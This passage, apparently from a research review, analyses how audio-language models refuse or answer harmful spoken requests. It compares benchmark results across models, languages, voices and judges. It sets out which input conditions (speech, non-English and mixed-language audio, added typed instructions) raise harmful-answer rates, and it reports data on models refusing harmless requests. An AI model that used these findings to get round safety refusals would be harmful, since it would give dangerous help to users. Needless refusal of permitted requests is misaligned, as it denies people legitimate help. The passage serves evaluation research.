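Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for the two Mini-Omni models. They answer even typed questions poorly, and many of the spoken requests they failed to refuse probably got a muddled reply that happened to be harmless. However, low ability alone does not explain Mini-Omni's drop in refusals. It was nearly as weak on text, where it refused 86% of the requests. With speech, its AlpacaEval score was only 0.39 lower, but it refused fewer than half as many requests.

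These results do not show how often the assistants gave harmful answers. LLaMA-Omni failed to refuse 461 spoken requests, but Chen and colleagues did not grade those replies for harm.

### What newer models score

VoiceBench has since become a standard test for developers of voice models, who usually publish the spoken AdvBench score alongside capability scores. The table below gives some of these refusal rates and the same models' accuracy on spoken OpenBookQA, both in percent. Among the sources, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) come from the Qwen developers at Alibaba, and *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) comes from the developers of Kimi-Audio. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) introduces Korean speech benchmarks and also gives results for the English originals.

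| Model | Spoken refusals | Spoken OpenBookQA | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 100.00 | 83.52 | Its own developers, *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.42 | 81.10 | Its own developers, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 99.3 | 89.7 | Its own developers, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 97.2 | 94.3 | Its own developers, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* |
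| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98.9 | 87.7 | Benchmark paper, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| GLM-4-Voice | 88.08 | 52.97 | Developers of Kimi-Audio, *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* |
| Megrez-3B-Omni | 87.69 | 28.35 | Developers of Qwen2.5-Omni, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 85.8 | 29.0 | Benchmark paper, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| Step-Audio-chat | 65.77 | 31.87 | Developers of Kimi-Audio, *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* |
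| Lyra-Base | 59.62 | 72.75 | Developers of Qwen2.5-Omni, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 56.2 | 77.1 | Benchmark paper, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.7 | 62.4 | Benchmark paper, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |

The test still separates models with many spoken refusals from models with few. Audio Flamingo 3 and Step-Audio 2 Mini answer spoken questions much better than LLaMA-Omni did, yet each refused less than 60% of the harmful requests. Better understanding evidently does not lead to more refusals. Megrez-3B-Omni and HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni scored close to guessing on OpenBookQA but refused more than 85% of the harmful requests.

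The test no longer distinguishes well among the best models. Each request counts for 0.19 points, so Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse three of the 520 requests and Kimi-Audio refused them all. Scores for a single model also vary between reports. Qwen2-Audio scores 96.73% in VoiceBench and in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, but 98.85% in *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, a difference of 11 requests. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Omni differ by about as much, so their scores are weak evidence on whether the Thinking version is less safe.

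The high scores deserve some caution because they mostly come from developers testing their own models. AdvBench's requests have been public since 2023 and most are blunt, so a developer can prepare a model for them, on purpose or through similar training data. The Qwen developers' short account of Qwen2.5-Omni's instruction training lists conversations in text, audio, images and mixtures of these but mentions no safety data, so the source of the model's refusals is unclear.

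These tables also contain no typed AdvBench scores. For the best models this is a minor omission, because a typed refusal rate cannot exceed 100%:

$$\text{spoken-typed gap} \le 100 - \text{spoken refusal rate}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni's gap on this test can be at most 0.58 points, and Kimi-Audio's cannot be positive. Audio Flamingo 3's gap could be as large as 51.3 points. It could also be zero if the model refuses typed requests as rarely as spoken ones, in which case speech would not be the problem.

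*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports refusal rates for both typed and spoken AdvBench requests at several stages of speech training. After 2,000 steps, a model built on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 96.73% of the typed requests and 77.50% of the spoken ones. After 10,000 steps, the rates were 99.04% and 98.46%, so the gap had shrunk from 19 points to less than one, although OpenBookQA accuracy was still 20 points lower on speech than on text. In another configuration, the refusal gap fell from 56 points after 2,000 steps to 25 after 4,000, partly because the refusal rate for typed requests dropped by almost four points. The gap narrowed with more speech training in both cases, so the gap a researcher measures can depend on when the developer stopped training.

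## Human recordings and languages other than English

In the tests described so far, most of the recordings came from speech synthesisers and most of the requests were in English. Two benchmarks from June 2026 cover the same five languages. RedVox consists of requests that volunteers recorded. SpeechJBB uses a synthetic voice, and some of its sentences mix two of the languages.

### The recordings in RedVox

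Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety evaluations for 11, only three of which clearly covered a language other than English. They then recruited 52 researchers from seven European institutions to record requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish for a dataset called RedVox. The requests come from two text benchmarks. M-ALERT covers crime, weapons, drugs, self-harm and sexual content, while SHADES collects stereotypes about social groups. About 31% of RedVox concerns stereotypes, where a bad answer endorses a prejudice rather than helping someone commit a crime.

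Only half of the volunteers agreed to have their data released publicly. In a questionnaire, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of their voice that contained harmful content, and 56.4% felt more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it than when they wrote it. Researchers avoid this problem when they use synthesised speech.

The published results use the released part, which has 3,414 entries from 26 voices. Only about a quarter of the entries, roughly 850, are spoken requests. The others combine a typed request with silence or noise. The released part has ten English voices but only three each for French and Spanish. Spanish has about 90 spoken requests, so a harmful-answer rate of 30% on them would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, even before allowing for the small number of speakers. Savoldi and colleagues compared the released part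 with the full collection and found that the eight models they tested ranked in almost the same order on both, and that the mix of labels differed very little.

The judge, GPT-5.5, reads each request and answer and assigns two labels. The first rates the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means that the harm depends on the context or that the answer falls between harmless and harmful. The second records whether the model understood the request, to identify answers that are safe only because the model misunderstood. On 250 answers labelled by people, the judge scored 0.89 out of 1 (macro F1, which averages accuracy over the classes) for telling safe answers from the rest, and 0.79 when it also had to separate controversial from unsafe ones. It scored 0.94 on understanding, but only nine of the 250 answers were unrelated to the request, so that score is based on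 little evidence.

### Unsafe answers by model and language

Five of the eight models are open: Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, Google's Gemma 4, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label. The column for other languages shows the lowest and highest of the four rates.

| Model | Unsafe, all languages | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, other languages | Controversial | Safe by accident |
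|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 3 | 1 | 2–5 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 | 2 | 6–8 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 5 | 12–19 | 13 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16 | 12 | 15–26 | 16 | 4 |
| Voxtral | 21 | 14 | 24–28 | 18 | 0 |

Qwen3-Omni's rate, 3.4% before rounding, is close to those of the three closed models, none of which exceeded 3.1%. Savoldi and colleagues describe Voxtral as giving a fully harmful response in about one in four cases, which fits its results in languages other than English better than its overall rate of 21%.

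Few of the open models' answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. OpenAI's closed GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of all eight models, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless for that reason, and 16% in German.

Averaged over the eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. All five open models did worse in each of the other four languages than in English. The requests differed slightly because the smaller language groups received only half the material that the English speakers recorded, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference that appears in every open model.

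A more serious limitation is that these totals mix spoken and typed requests, most of them typed. The doubling outside English therefore mainly reflects how the models handle text in other languages, at least when some sound accompanies it.

### Spoken requests with a typed follow-up

To compare kinds of input, Savoldi and colleagues add the unsafe and controversial shares together. Speech was the worst condition, with combined shares from 10% to 44% depending on the model. The 44% belongs to Phi-4-Multimodal. Its combined share over all entries is only about 32%, so the share on its typed requests must be much lower. If a quarter of the entries are spoken, the rest average

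$$\frac{32 - 0.25 \times 44}{0.75} = 28$$

percent, or about 16 points less than speech. Phi-4-Multimodal is also the model whose developers documented the broadest safety evaluation in the survey, covering eight languages with spoken input. Adding sound without speech to a typed request also raised the combined share in the open models, by up to 20 points for Voxtral, although in Qwen3-Omni only one type of sound did so.

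The spoken and typed versions of a RedVox request differ slightly. In the spoken version, a volunteer says the harmful part aloud, such as a criminal aim, and a short typed line then asks the model for advice. In the typed version, the whole request is text, and volunteers reworded some items so they would work as a single question. The difference between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of splitting the request between speech and text.

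That effect could be large. Savoldi and colleagues adopted the arrangement partly from Yang and colleagues, who found that Qwen2-Audio had a big spoken-typed gap with a typed instruction and a very small one without it. Savoldi and colleagues left a purely spoken condition out of RedVox because models follow spoken instructions less well, which could have produced more unrelated answers. They could have made a closer typed control by putting a transcript of the recording above the same follow-up line. The judge reads exactly this text for spoken requests.

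### Does it matter that the voice is human?

RedVox has no synthetic readings of the same requests, so it can't be used to compare human and synthetic speech. Peng and colleagues had six doctoral students record some of their English requests. Averaged over the twelve audio-language models in JALMBench, the harmful-answer rate was 21.5% for these recordings, compared with 22.1% for the default synthetic voice. SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% with the synthetic voice to 33.5% with the human recordings, and no other model's rate changed by more than 2.2 points. For plain requests in English, synthetic speech seems to be a fair substitute for a person reading aloud.

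Differences between speakers were also mostly small in RedVox. Savoldi and colleagues used the full collection for this comparison because 13 of its 18 English speakers are non-native. Several models gave non-native speakers somewhat worse results, but the effect was negligible in most models. It was largest for GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more unrelated answers. The researchers found no consistent difference between men and women.

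All these results come from people reading prepared text. Someone who makes up a request while speaking will hesitate and rephrase, and neither study covers such speech.

### One language or two

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) started from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They translated all the requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian and had a synthesiser read them in a single voice. They also had GPT-4o write versions that mix two languages within a sentence, as many bilingual people do when they talk. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the texts and recordings.

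In SpeechJBB, the harmful part and the question are both spoken, so it is closer to ordinary use of a voice assistant than RedVox is. Most models still received a typed system prompt telling them to respond directly, without preamble. Voxtral does not accept system prompts, so Ceccatelli and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message, before the recording. Voxtral therefore received typed user text with every spoken request in both studies. Audio Flamingo 3 tended to describe the recordings instead of answering them, so it had to transcribe each one and then reply to its own transcript.

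GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (off-topic replies that neither refuse nor help) and harmful answers. An on-topic reply counts as harmful if it contributes anything to the harmful goal, which is a fairly low bar. GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters 85% of the time in a check on 180 answers. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was a deflection or harmful, and only 0.6% of the comparisons confused a refusal with a harmful answer.

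The table shows the results for the seven open models, in percent. "One language" is the average over the five languages, including English.

| Model | Harmful answers, one language | Harmful answers, two non-English languages | Refusals of harmful requests, one language | Refusals of harmless requests, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 4.6 | 14.2 | 95.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2 | 12.3 | 94.6 | 19.4 |
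| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8 | 15.7 | 89.4 | 17.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 75.0 | 12.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 24.8 | 10.7 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Voxtral | 46.8 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 2.0 |

Qwen3-Omni, Gemma 4 and Voxtral rank in the same order as in RedVox. Gemma 4's rate of harmful answers is much higher than in RedVox, where 5% of its answers were unsafe and 12% controversial, but the requests and the definitions of harm differ. Compared with the earlier Gemma 3n, Gemma 4 gave far more harmful answers but also refused harmless requests much less often, so it may simply be more likely to answer any request.

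Ceccatelli and colleagues report results for speech only. Without typed rates for the same requests, their results don't show how much of Voxtral's 46.8% is due to speech.

They conclude that harmful answers increase from one language to a mixture with English, and again to a mixture of two other languages. The first step is hardly visible, because the average over all nine models rises only from 16.39% to 17.01%, and it falls for three of them. The second step is clearer, with an average of 20.92%, but the comparison with 16.39% is not quite fair. English usually had the lowest rate, and the one-language average includes it while the last group leaves it out. If e is the average English rate, the other four languages average

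$$m = \frac{5 \times 16.39 - e}{4}$$

percent. With an English rate of 10%, for instance, m would be 18.0%, and mixing languages would account for about 3 of the 4.5 points. If the models had given no harmful answers at all in English, m would be 20.5%, which leaves almost nothing for the mixing to explain.

### Telling misunderstanding from a lost refusal

Ceccatelli and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether the models understood the requests, using harmless requests as a control. Across the nine models, the share of harmless requests that the models carried out correctly fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in mixtures of two non-English languages, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models evidently found mixed speech harder to understand.

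Misunderstanding on its own should reduce harmful answers, because a model that has lost the thread of a request is unlikely to give useful help with it. Yet harmful answers went up. Off-topic replies to harmful requests increased as well, from 2.00% to 9.28%, which partly hides the change. Among the replies that stayed on topic or refused, the harmful share rose from

$$\frac{16.39}{100 - 2.00} = 16.7\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{20.92}{100 - 9.28} = 23.1\%.$$

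This is good evidence that the models stopped refusing some requests they had understood, though the second group contains no English, which affects these figures too.

Voxtral is the clearest case of a model whose harmful answers cannot be mainly due to poor understanding. It carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests in two non-English languages and gave harmful answers to 49.8% of the harmful ones. It also solved 72.9% of a set of spoken school mathematics problems. Its transcripts were poor outside English, with a word overlap of only 49% in German, but it sorted recordings by topic equally well in all five languages.

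SALMONN, by contrast, could transcribe almost nothing, with an average word overlap of 3.8%, and solved 2.2% of the mathematics problems. It refused 72.0% of the harmful requests in one language, but also 61.8% of the harmless ones. A model that detected the harm would show a much larger difference, as Voxtral does, refusing 51.4% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Some of SALMONN's refusals may be empty outputs, which the judge counted as refusals.

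Gemma 3n refused 95.0% of the harmful requests, but it also refused 39.4% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-Omni refused almost as many harmful requests and only half as many harmless ones. The harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so these figures do not show how often the models would refuse everyday questions.

### The gap by language when the words are the same

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) compares fully spoken requests with the same words in writing, which neither RedVox nor SpeechJBB does. Before testing distortions of the sound, the researchers translated the 520 AdvBench requests into five languages and gave them, typed and in clean synthetic speech, to five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. They chose models that refused nearly all the spoken requests in VoiceBench.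 The judge was Llama Guard 3. The table gives average harmful-answer rates in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Language | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38 | 2.02 | −0.36 |
| Portuguese | 6.13 | 6.29 | 0.16 |
| French | about 3.5 | 4.79 | about 1.3 |
| Spanish | 3.15 | 5.44 | 2.29 |
| Italian | 4.07 | 6.54 | 2.47 |
| German | 3.92 | 12.31 | 8.39 |

(The typed French rate follows from the averages that Roh and colleagues give for each model.)

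The models gave harmful answers to typed requests somewhat more often in other languages than in English, and speech raised the rate further in four of the five other languages. Testing only in English would have suggested that speech made no difference. German stands out because all five models gave harmful answers to spoken requests more often in German than in English, and Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 1.92% to 9.71%.

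Across all six languages, spoken requests succeeded 6.2% of the time on average and typed ones 3.9%, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio of 3.1 given in the paper's abstract for multilingual audio is for German alone. Roh and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the models lack safety training on audio and because small errors in recognising speech let some requests through. The lack of audio safety training does not explain why the gap is missing in English, unless the models process English speech so much like text that they need no such training.

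### Why another benchmark found the opposite

Peng and colleagues also translated their requests and had a synthesiser read them in nine languages, but in this test the models gave harmful answers less often, on average, in other languages than in English. They suspect that the models were trained on too little data in those languages.

The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. Savoldi and colleagues picked only models that support all five RedVox languages, and Roh and colleagues picked models built on Whisper, which recognises over 100 languages. Peng and colleagues did not select models by language coverage. Their judge counts an irrelevant reply as harmless, so if enough models could not follow the language, the average rate of harmful replies would fall even if the other models became less safe. Qwen2-Audio, which appears in all three studies, fits this explanation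 because its rate also rose in eight of Peng and colleagues' nine languages.

In SpeechJBB, harmful answers increased in eight of the nine models when the requests changed from one language to a mixture of two non-English ones. The exception was SALMONN, which understood the least, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

Research on text models has found similar results. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that models mostly gave more harmful answers to direct harmful requests in other languages than in English, but less harmful answers to prompts with a long role-play framing. Even when Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse a role-play prompt, its answers scored 51 for harmfulness in other languages and 73 in English, which suggests that it followed the framing less competently in other languages. *Disentangling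 Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) also found that weaker models can give less harmful answers either because they refuse or because they don't understand the language.

For Peng and colleagues' models, this explanation is still an inference. Counting the off-topic replies in each language would test it. If the explanation is right, those replies should be most common in the models whose harmful-answer rates fell furthest, and excluding them should eliminate the drop.

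## Why studies disagree about the same model

Speaking harmful requests instead of typing them raises Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate by 28 points in one study and barely raises it in two others. The table shows these results along with those for SALMONN-13B and LLaMA-Omni. Each cell gives the typed rate, the spoken rate and, in brackets, the difference (spoken minus typed). Chen and colleagues counted refusals, so their row shows the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

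| Study and measure | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-13B | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, per question, with a typed instruction | 28.5 → 56.7 (28.2) | 70.3 → 75.3 (5.0) | – |
| Yang and colleagues, per attempt, with a typed instruction | 10.9 → 28.1 (17.2) | 62.6 → 68.8 (6.2) | – |
| Yang and colleagues, per attempt, no added instruction | 6.6 → 10.1 (3.5) | 38.9 → – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, not refused | 3.3 → 3.3 (0.0) | – | 1.5 → 88.7 (87.1) |
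| Peng and colleagues, harmful | 6.9 → 7.3 (0.4) | 38.2 → 38.6 (0.4) | 9.6 → 58.9 (49.3) |

Of these three models, only LLaMA-Omni has a large gap in more than one study. Qwen2-Audio has a large gap only when Yang and colleagues add a typed instruction to the recording. SALMONN's gap is small in every row, although its spoken rate is 75% in one row and 39% in another. Each 0.4-point gap in the last row is a difference of one request out of 246.

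Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues got nearly the same rates on plain typed requests: 6.6% and 6.9% for Qwen2-Audio, and 38.9% and 38.2% for SALMONN. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two studies used different requests, judges and ways of generating answers. Still, it suggests that those differences are not the main reason for the 28 points, and that the typed instruction is worth examining more closely.

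### The typed instruction and the five attempts

For their headline Qwen2-Audio gap, Yang and colleagues included an instruction to give detailed steps and counted every question that drew a harmful answer in any of five attempts. Their results also let readers calculate the gap with either choice removed. The table shows the gap between spoken and typed requests in points.

| | Per question (any of five attempts) | Per attempt |
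|---|---|---|
| With the typed instruction | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| Without it | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The instruction affects the gap more than the counting method does. Removing it shrinks the gap by 24 points when results are counted by question and by 14 when they are counted by attempt. Counting by attempt instead of by question shrinks the gap by 11 points with the instruction but by only one without it, so the effect of the five attempts depends on whether the instruction is present.

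The remaining 3.5 points are compatible with the 0.4-point gap that Peng and colleagues found. In their test, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 17 typed requests and 18 spoken ones, so the typed and spoken outcomes differed for at most 35 of the 246 requests. If they differed for all 35, the 95% interval around the gap would extend about 4.7 points either way.

Making five attempts per question widens the gap because low risks grow quickly with repetition. If every question carried the same risk, the per-attempt rates of 10.93% for typed questions and 28.11% for spoken ones would become per-question rates of 43.9% and 80.8%, a gap of 37 points. The measured gap is smaller because the risk varies between questions. Spoken questions that drew any harmful answers drew an average of 2.5 in five attempts, and typed ones drew 1.9.

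Peng and colleagues instead took one answer per request using greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most likely word at every step. A request that gets a harmful answer in 30% of random attempts will often get a refusal under greedy decoding, because the model usually refuses it. Greedy decoding can therefore hide a gap that comes from many requests, each with a moderate chance of a harmful answer. Running Qwen2-Audio both ways on the same requests would show how much of the gap is hidden, but neither study did this.

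Other instructions can also change refusal rates. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of needless refusals, compares three kinds of system prompt and finds that refusal rates change noticeably for most audio-language models. Refusals generally rise when the prompt stresses safety and tend to fall when it stresses helpfulness, though MiMo-Audio changes little. Even if typed and spoken requests use the same system prompt, it can change the gap between them if the model gives it more weight in one form than in the other.

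### What each judge counts

An inaccurate judge does not necessarily create a gap. Suppose that it flags a share s of the harmful answers and, by mistake, a share f of the harmless ones. If the true harmful-answer rates are h_T for typed and h_S for spoken requests, the measured gap is

$$(s-f)(h_S-h_T).$$

If a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whether the request was spoken or typed, the measured gap would be 85% of the true gap. Llama Guard's false positives may therefore have raised Yang and colleagues' rates, but they could not have created a gap where none existed unless the classifier's error rates differed between answers to spoken and typed requests.

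Measuring harm with a list of refusal phrases is likely to overstate the harm in replies to spoken requests, because it counts any reply without such a phrase as harmful, and more of the harmless replies to spoken requests miss the point instead of refusing. Peng and colleagues also noticed that SALMONN often agreed to help and then wrote nothing further. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful content.

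Four open models appear in both VoiceBench and JALMBench. The table compares the percentage of requests they did not refuse in VoiceBench with the percentage that got a harmful answer in JALMBench.

| Model | Typed, not refused | Typed, harmful | Spoken, not refused | Spoken, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 1.5 | 9.6 | 88.7 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 73.3 | 41.5 |
| DiVA | 0.8 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
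| Qwen2-Audio | 3.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

LLaMA-Omni has the largest gap in both studies, followed by VITA-1.0, but the sizes of the gaps differ between the studies. For these two models, the share of spoken requests not refused in VoiceBench is about 30 points higher than the share answered harmfully in the other study, as would be expected if many of the unrefused replies in VoiceBench were harmless.

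On typed requests the order is reversed for all four models, and the phrase list can hardly be the reason. A harmful answer seldom contains an apology, so if both studies had used the same requests, the share not refused should have been at least as high as the share answered harmfully. Peng and colleagues' requests must be easier for a model to answer, or their judge must use a broader definition of harm, and probably both are true. Their judge receives a long list of uses that OpenAI prohibits, including gambling, personal financial advice and mass-produced campaign material, and the prompt states in advance that the model should not comply.

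### Other requests, other voices

The choice of requests can matter more than anything else in a study's design. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 99% of the spoken AdvBench requests in its developers' test and an average of 89% of the spoken requests in SpeechJBB across five languages. In a benchmark for smart glasses, described below, the model's 7-billion-parameter version refused 23%, even though the researchers also counted answers that withheld dangerous help without explicitly refusing. The smart-glasses requests come with video and are often less blunt than AdvBench's.

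The choice of request set affects the gap as well as the refusal rates themselves. The drop in refusals from typed to spoken requests can't be larger than the typed refusal rate. Most models refuse nearly all of AdvBench when it is typed, so the drop there can approach 100 points. On a set that a model refuses half the time when typed, the same weakness can produce a drop of at most 50 points.

The voice can change the result for a single model too. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% with the synthesiser's default voice, which is neither clearly male nor female, to 15.4% with either a male or a female voice. That would widen its spoken-typed gap from 0.4 points to 8.5. SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with a British accent, which may mean that it understood less of the speech. Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice has little effect, and their averages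 support this, at 22.1% for the default voice, 23.5% for the male voice and 23.4% for the female one.

Reported rates can differ even when the voice is the same. For GLM-4-Voice on the default recordings, the paper lists a harmful-answer rate of 19.5% in one table and 26.4% in another, without explaining the difference. The typed rate is 18.7%, so the gap between spoken and typed requests is either 0.8 or 7.7 points.

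### Silence in the typed version

Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to some typed requests, but they gave Qwen2-Audio and DiVA text alone, so the silence cannot explain Qwen2-Audio's small gap in JALMBench.

Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that adding silent audio to a typed request probably matters little for SALMONN. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the internal representation of the question moved gradually away from its text-only form as the silence grew longer, whereas in the Qwen models silence of any length moved it abruptly.

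LLaMA-Omni had no such test, but the four models in both JALMBench and VoiceBench allow a rough estimate. The typed rates of LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, which received silence in JALMBench, are about 8 points higher there than their shares of unrefused requests in VoiceBench. For Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, the difference is about 4 points. If silence accounts for the extra 4 points, LLaMA-Omni's gap without it would be about 53 points rather than 49. Four models are too few to establish this, and the correction would be small compared with the gap.

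### Did the model understand what it refused?

Misunderstanding can make a model look safer on speech than on text. In JALMBench, the harmful-answer rate of Spirit LM, an open model that takes speech as discrete tokens, fell from 56.1% on typed requests to 27.2% on spoken ones, and SpeechGPT's fell from 29.8% to 20.7%. Peng and colleagues attribute both to poor performance on audio. These two models also pull down the average over all twelve models in the benchmark, which rises from 17.0% to 21.5%. Without them it rises from 11.9% to 21.0%, twice as large a gap. (Most of that increase comes from LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0. The other eight models have an average gap of 1.7 points.)

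Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured understanding and refusal separately. They tested assistants like those built into smart glasses, which receive a spoken request along with video from the wearer's viewpoint. Their benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests read by a speech synthesiser. Besides collecting each model's answer, they asked it what the user wanted to do, whether this could cause harm, who would be affected and how. GPT-4.1 compared these replies with reference annotations. A request counted as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its description of the harm.

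Every request then has one of four outcomes. The table shows the percentage of requests with each outcome for the seven open models when they answered in text.

| Model | Not understood, answered | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Understood, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 64.5 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 62.6 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 53.4 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 7.1 |
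| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.9 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.6 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 30.0 |

All seven models most often answered the request without recognising that it was harmful. The refusal rate alone does not show large differences between them. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 23% of the requests and VITA-1.5 refused 26%, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had understood most of the requests it refused, while VITA-1.5 had understood only about one in six of those it refused.

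"Not understood" can mean that a model missed the requested action or that it missed the harm. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B named the intended action for 75% of the requests but identified the harm for only 37%. VITA-1.5 named the action for only 34%. Its failures resemble misheard speech, though the video may also have contributed.

Nine models, two of them closed, refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 accounts for much of that difference. For the open models alone, the rates calculated from the table are 38% and 23%. *VoxSafeBench* describes a related problem in Google's closed Gemini-3-Flash, which flagged most English prompts in one group of attacks as unsafe but refused few of them.

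These rates help to estimate how many refusals a model could lose through misunderstanding alone. If speech lowers the share of understood requests by Δu, while the refusal rates r_u for understood and r_n for other requests stay the same, the loss is

$$\Delta u\,(r_u - r_n).$$

The open models refuse 38% of the requests they understand and 23% of those they don't, so a 20-point drop in understanding would lower their refusal rate by 3 points. On AdvBench, where a model may refuse 98% of the requests it understands, the same drop would lower the rate by 15 points if the model still refused 23% of those it didn't understand. Misunderstanding can therefore look most like a loss of safety on blunt requests that models nearly always refuse.

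The separate questions are an imperfect test, because a model may identify a danger when asked about it but miss it when answering the request, or the reverse. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 refused one request about secret filming but then called it harmless when asked the follow-up questions. Han and colleagues' main results also cover only spoken requests, so it is unclear how the four shares would change if a user typed the same words.

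### A loss of 31% that could mean 3 points or 21

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, tried to exclude misunderstandings before scoring safety. They gave Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal 1,400 harmful requests in 14 categories, both typed and spoken in one synthetic female voice. A judge model first decided whether each answer showed understanding of the request. It then labelled the answer as a refusal, a harmless reply, a risky reply with warnings or a plainly harmful reply. The paper counts the last two as successful attacks, even though the requests are plain.

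| Spoken requests that the model understood (%) | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Harmless replies | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| Risky or harmful replies | 11.4 | 9.9 |

Qwen2-Audio refused less than half of these requests but 97% of the spoken requests in VoiceBench. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because 88% of its answers to these requests were either refusals or harmless replies. Some categories, such as controversial topics, include requests that a model can answer safely.

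The reported percentages imply that about 91% of Qwen2-Audio's answers passed the check for understanding. This check is lenient because it accepts any answer related to the request, and the judge is instructed to accept refusals too. A stock apology can therefore pass even if the model did not understand the request, which Han and colleagues' separate questions might have revealed.

Aloufi and colleagues report a relative loss of safety of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal when requests change from text to audio. They define this measure only in words, and the appendix refers to a table of cross-modal results that is not included. Without the typed rates, the percentages could describe very different gaps. If the 31% is a rise in risky and harmful replies, Qwen2-Audio's spoken rate of 11.44% implies a typed rate of 11.44/1.31 = 8.7%, a gap of under 3 points. If it is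 a fall in refusals, the spoken refusal rate of 46.21% implies a typed rate of 46.21/0.69 = 67%, a gap of 21 points. Other researchers found small gaps for plain requests, which would fit the first reading but make this study an outlier under the second.

The toxicity results don't resolve the disagreement, because toxicity is a poor measure of harmful help. An automatic classifier scored how offensive the language was in risky and harmful answers. Phi-4-Multimodal's answers were somewhat more toxic when requests were spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's were somewhat more toxic when requests were typed, so by this measure Qwen2-Audio looks slightly better on speech than on text. But Qwen2-Audio gave its highest share of risky or harmful answers, 21%, to requests about drugs, and those answers had one of its lowest toxicity scores, because harmful instructions can be written in inoffensive language.

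The safety labels may also be unreliable. A co-author labelled a sample of 150 answers without seeing the judge's decisions. Agreement with the judge was 85% across several tasks combined, but only 68% on the safety labels. Disagreements between neighbouring labels may not always change whether an answer counts as harmful, but the paper doesn't report agreement on that simpler distinction.

### What a comparable measurement would have to report

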